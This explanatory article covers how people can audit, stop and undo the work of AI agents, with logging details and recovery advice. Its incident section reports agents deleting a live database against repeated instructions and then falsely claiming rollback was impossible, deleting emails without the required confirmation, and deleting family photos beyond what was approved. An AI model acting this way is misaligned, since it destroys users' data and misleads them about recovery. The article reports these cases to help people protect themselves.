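Local transcripts show what people asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device", as Anthropic puts it. They are more independent than a closing summary because they include each request Claude made to a tool. But if an employee asked Claude to price a staff trip to the aquarium, an auditor might see a search for ticket prices and a final figure without being able to tell whether the search had returned a child's price.

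Anthropic also offers a live stream of events on its Team and Enterprise plans, which an administrator has to set up. *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the stream can record every use of a tool, whether the tool worked, which folders the person connected, and whether the person or an automatic rule approved the action. Newer versions of the desktop app also record the automatic reviewer's verdict. By default, current versions leave out the text of requests and replies and the details of what each tool did. In the product that merges chat with Cowork, the stream never includes that text or those details for work that Claude moves to the cloud.

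These events are good evidence of when something happened and who was responsible for the account, but weaker evidence of oversight. An entry marked as approved by the user proves that someone clicked a button, but not that they read the request. "Success" means that the tool ran, even if it entered the wrong amount.

OpenAI's records are available to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes an append-only log, in which new entries never overwrite old ones. OpenAI keeps the log for only 30 days, so an employer who may need it later has to download it regularly. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists logs for workspace agents, which organisations set up for their staff. These logs cover when an agent runs, what triggers it, and its use of connected apps, skills and memory. For the old ChatGPT agent, OpenAI logged conversations but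 not individual actions, so an auditor could not check what the agent reported against what it did.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in local transcripts, so a password that an employee pastes into the chat may be readable by the employer's reviewers for years. An organisation that collects full transcripts needs to limit who can open them.

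People with individual subscriptions have to rely on their chat history and whatever the other party sends them. They may lose the chat history if they delete old conversations. With ChatGPT agent, deleting a conversation also deleted its screenshots. Anyone who might later need to dispute a booking or a claim should save the confirmation somewhere else before deleting the conversation.

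## Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Someone who notices a mistake while the agent is working can stop the agent to prevent further damage, but stopping does not undo finished actions. People who delegate by chat often step away until the work is finished, and by then they can only try to undo the mistake. Being able to undo is therefore usually more valuable to them than a stop button.

### Pause, takeover and stop

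Current products offer several ways to intervene, and the agent responds differently to each.

| Control | What the agent does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits for an answer, a login or an approval | The task stays open and resumes when the person responds |
| New message during the task | Keeps working, and takes the message into account at a later step | The current action may finish first |
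| Takeover | Waits while the person operates its browser | The agent may carry on from wherever they leave the page |
| Stop | Ends the run | Finished actions stay finished |

The effect of stopping an agent depends on how far its current action has got. If the agent is still filling in a refund form, the airline has usually received nothing, but once it has clicked "Submit", stopping it does not withdraw the claim. If it has started a script that deletes 500 files, stopping it partway might leave 200 of them deleted. A script may also keep running after the agent's run has ended. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a help page for an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, gives a separate command for ending programs that the agent has started in the background.

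Closing the laptop does not reliably stop an agent, because OpenAI's cloud browser and Cowork both run remotely. The exceptions on Anthropic's individual plans are Cowork tasks started on the person's own computer before 6 October 2026, which may end when the computer goes to sleep. Quitting the Claude desktop app disconnects a remote task from the computer, according to Anthropic, but Claude can still use any online account the person has connected, such as email.

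Anthropic promises that people can stop Claude at any point while it is controlling their desktop. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, pressing Escape does this from any program. The software intercepts the key press, so a prompt injection can't use it to close a dialog box. This is a good emergency control for someone at the keyboard, but it doesn't help someone who is out with only their phone.

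### When "stop" is only a message

A stop button signals the software that runs the agent, and the software ends the loop regardless of what the model would have done next. A chat message normally goes to the model instead, so it works only if the model follows it, as with the instruction to leave the November booking alone.

OpenClaw accepts both kinds of stop in the same chat box, which makes them easy to confuse. Its software recognises 20 English phrases, including "stop", "please stop" and "abort", and ends the run if one of them is the entire message. By default, it passes any other message to the model as guidance, which takes effect the next time the model is due to respond. "Stop" should therefore end the run, but a user who writes "Stop, those are my work emails" is only asking the model to reconsider.

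People in a hurry are likely to write the longer message, because they would explain the problem that way to a human assistant. They can change a setting so that every new message ends the current run and starts a new one, but they have to know about the setting beforehand. A visible stop button would be better for someone who has never read the help page.

### Delegating from a phone

Messaging an agent from a phone is probably the easiest way to delegate. One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* says OpenClaw spread rapidly because people can reach it through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, which they already use. The article also describes OpenClaw as hard to use and "a security nightmare", so sending requests to it is easy even if setting it up is not. With Anthropic's Dispatch for Cowork, a person similarly sends a message from the Claude app on their phone, and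 Claude works on their desktop computer, which has to be awake.

In one test, the article's author asked Claude from his phone to check whether a graph in a recent presentation was up to date and to replace it if not. Claude searched his computer for newer data but got stuck when a website blocked a download. He sent a link to a newer paper, and Claude cut out the graph and put it into the slide. The request took little effort, but checking the result means comparing the slide with a research paper, which is awkward on a phone.

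People who delegate tasks remotely also tend to see less of the work. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude sends the outcome, such as a finished spreadsheet, rather than every step. Dispatch splits a request into separate tasks, and the person can still open each one to read what Claude did, but one request may produce several transcripts. OpenClaw leaves most messages about its tools out of the chat unless the person turns on a more detailed view. Its help page mentions this only in answer to people who want to hide the messages.

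If the person is away and nobody answers an approval request from Dispatch within ten minutes, Anthropic denies it automatically and the task continues without that action. This is safer than approving by default, but the person may come back to a report with a part missing. ChatGPT's cloud browser waits for an answer, so it doesn't skip the action but may sit idle for hours.

Dispatch does not yet fully support Claude's "Always ask" setting for individual tools. Someone who relies on that setting to check outgoing email would be safer blocking the sending tool before delegating from a phone. Anthropic warns that instructions sent from a phone could lead to actions on the computer that are "difficult or impossible to undo". It advises people not to turn Dispatch on until they know how to disconnect quickly.

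### Three reported losses

The best-known accounts of agents destroying people's data come mainly from the users' own posts and screenshots. In the earliest case, the company's chief executive also confirmed the deletion.

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, asked Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. He directed it by chat for about 100 hours. According to SaaStr, he repeatedly told it not to change anything for the time being, and wrote eleven of these warnings in capital letters. In July 2025, the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

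Nothing interrupted the deletion, and Lemkin discovered the loss only afterwards, when he questioned the agent. The agent then wrote in the chat, falsely, that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described such a feature. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demonstration but that he lost around 100 hours of work.

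SaaStr's account says the agent "lied", but also mentions a simpler explanation, that it had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claims. Eleven warnings in capitals had not prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test data and live data, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

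In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, let the agent OpenClaw work on her real inbox after using it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit within what the model can read at once.

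Yue noticed the deletions on her phone as they happened. According to PC Gamer, her screenshots show that she typed "do not do that" and then several variations on "stop", but never "stop" by itself. The deletions ended only after she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down all its processes. It is unclear how many emails she lost or whether she got them back.

Someone replied to Yue that "stop" by itself would have worked. That may be true, but OpenClaw's list of stop phrases now also includes "do not do that", so either the list has grown since February or the control failed. PC Gamer acknowledges that the story may not be real, because trying "stop" on its own seems obvious. But people who panic don't always try the obvious thing, and a safety control should work for them too.

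In early 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that Cowork asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs.

Davidov learned of the deletion from Claude, after it was complete. *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes Claude's message, which explained that a script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The command had bypassed the Trash, and according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, neither Time Machine (the Mac's backup program) nor ordinary recovery tools brought the photographs back. Apple's support staff finally pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he watched tens of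 thousands of files load.

It is unclear whether the software treated Davidov's approval for the Office files as permission to delete the photographs too, but the request gave him no reason to think of photographs. A prompt that listed the folders and the number of files in each might have alerted him, if the software had counted the files. A prompt based on the agent's unchecked assumption would have described the folder as empty.

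### How much a faster stop would have saved

Only Yue could have saved anything by stopping her agent sooner. When an agent deletes items one after another, the loss grows with every second:

items lost = items deleted per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose an agent deletes two emails per second and the person notices after five seconds. If they can stop it from their phone in another five seconds, they lose 20 emails. If they need a minute to run to another room, they lose 130. Lemkin and Davidov learned about their losses too late for any stop control to help. A single command can also delete a whole folder before even an attentive person could react.

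Technical knowledge did not prevent the losses. Yue worked on AI safety professionally, and Lemkin and Davidov both made their living from technology companies. Yue's knowledge did help her end the agent's processes once she was at the computer, but someone without it could have switched the computer off. Davidov recovered the photographs by phoning Apple, which takes no technical skill.

### What a person can undo

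The table lists common actions roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest, although the details depend on the service.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or renamed files | Put them back, preferably from a list of the old names and locations | The contents of any file that another one overwrote |
| Changed account settings | Restore the old settings, if the person knows what they were | Anything that happened in the meantime, such as private posts becoming public |
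| Deleted files | Look in the trash, the cloud service's deleted files and any backup | Files that bypassed the trash and exist nowhere else |
| Payments | Cancel the order, ask for a refund or dispute the card payment | A non-refundable ticket, or a bank transfer to a fraudster |
| Sent messages | Cancel within the few seconds that some email programs allow, or send a correction | What the recipient has already read |

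Even reversible actions can be tedious to undo in large numbers. Moving one file back takes a few seconds, but moving 400 back to dozens of folders could take an afternoon. The person can make this much easier by asking the agent, before it starts, to save a list of each file's old and new locations.

Recovery often has a deadline. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, people have 30 days to restore a deleted file, unless they have permanently removed it. If a scheduled task deletes a tax document on 1 March and its owner doesn't look for it until 10 April, the 30 days have passed. Anthropic advises checking the results after every scheduled run. This lets people find mistakes while they can still correct them, but it uses some of the time that scheduling saves.

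### Preparing without a terminal

Four precautions cover most of the actions in the table, and none of them depends on watching the agent.

**A backup that the agent can delete is poor protection.** The developer Alexey Grigorev lost years of a website's records when Claude Code deleted them along with the snapshots meant for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. The incident ended fairly well for him. For files at home, an external drive works well if the person unplugs it after each backup. They should also try restoring one file to check that the backup works.

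Deleting a file from a synchronised folder on one device normally removes it from the others too, so the folder is not a full backup. Davidov's photographs had disappeared from both the computer and iCloud Drive. They survived because Apple kept the deleted copies for a while.

**The agent can work on a copy of the folder.** The originals then stay intact, as Wolpers's did, even if the agent ruins the copy. Copying is quick for a folder of documents but less practical for a huge photo collection, which might not fit on the disk twice. In that case, the person can start by having the agent sort one year of photos. The copy should go into a new folder, and only that folder should be connected to the agent. If the originals are in the connected folder too, a script that deletes the wrong folder can delete them.

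The person can let the agent write email drafts but block its tool for sending them. The person then has to click once to send each email, which is reasonable for five important emails but tiresome for 200 routine ones. They can also read each message in the email program before sending it, with the real recipient shown at the top.

A spending limit on the payment method, such as a prepaid card with £50 on it, limits the loss even if the agent misunderstands the instruction "Don't spend more than £50". The limit should cover total spending, not just each purchase, because an agent that repeats a £50 order five times spends £250. A prepaid card may not suit hotels or car hire companies that require a deposit.

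Account settings are harder to protect in advance. People can at least take a screenshot of the settings page to record the old values, and they can make important changes themselves, such as updating a recovery email address.

### What to do when something goes wrong

The steps below first limit the damage, then repair it. This advice is based on the incidents and on how the products work, but it has not been tested.

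1. **Stop the run.** Use the stop button if there is one. In OpenClaw, send "stop" by itself, and repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Explain the problem later.
2. **If the agent continues, cut off its access.** Quit the desktop app to protect local files, and disconnect any email or other account the agent is using. If it was working in a cloud browser, clear the signed-in session as well. If the agent itself runs on a computer at home, switch that computer off.
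3. **Pause scheduled tasks that could repeat the mistake.** Stopping one run may not cancel the next.
4. **Keep the evidence.** Don't empty the trash or delete the conversation, and don't let the agent start repairs. A repair script written in haste could overwrite the files that are still intact.
5. **Find out what changed.** Check the files, the "Sent" folder and the accounts themselves, not just the agent's own list.
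6. **Deal with the most urgent problems first.** Call the bank about an unauthorised payment, change an exposed password, and warn anyone who received a harmful message. Files that a cloud service will keep for another 29 days can wait until the evening. If a file has no other copy, use the computer as little as possible, because new data may overwrite it.
7. **Restore files to a new folder.** Check them before replacing anything. If the agent claims that recovery is impossible, look at the service's help pages or contact its support staff, as Davidov did.
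8. **Change a setting before trying again.** IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes OpenClaw's assurance to Yue that "It won't happen again." The agent could lose that promise in the same way as it lost her original instruction, so she would be safer removing its permission to delete email.
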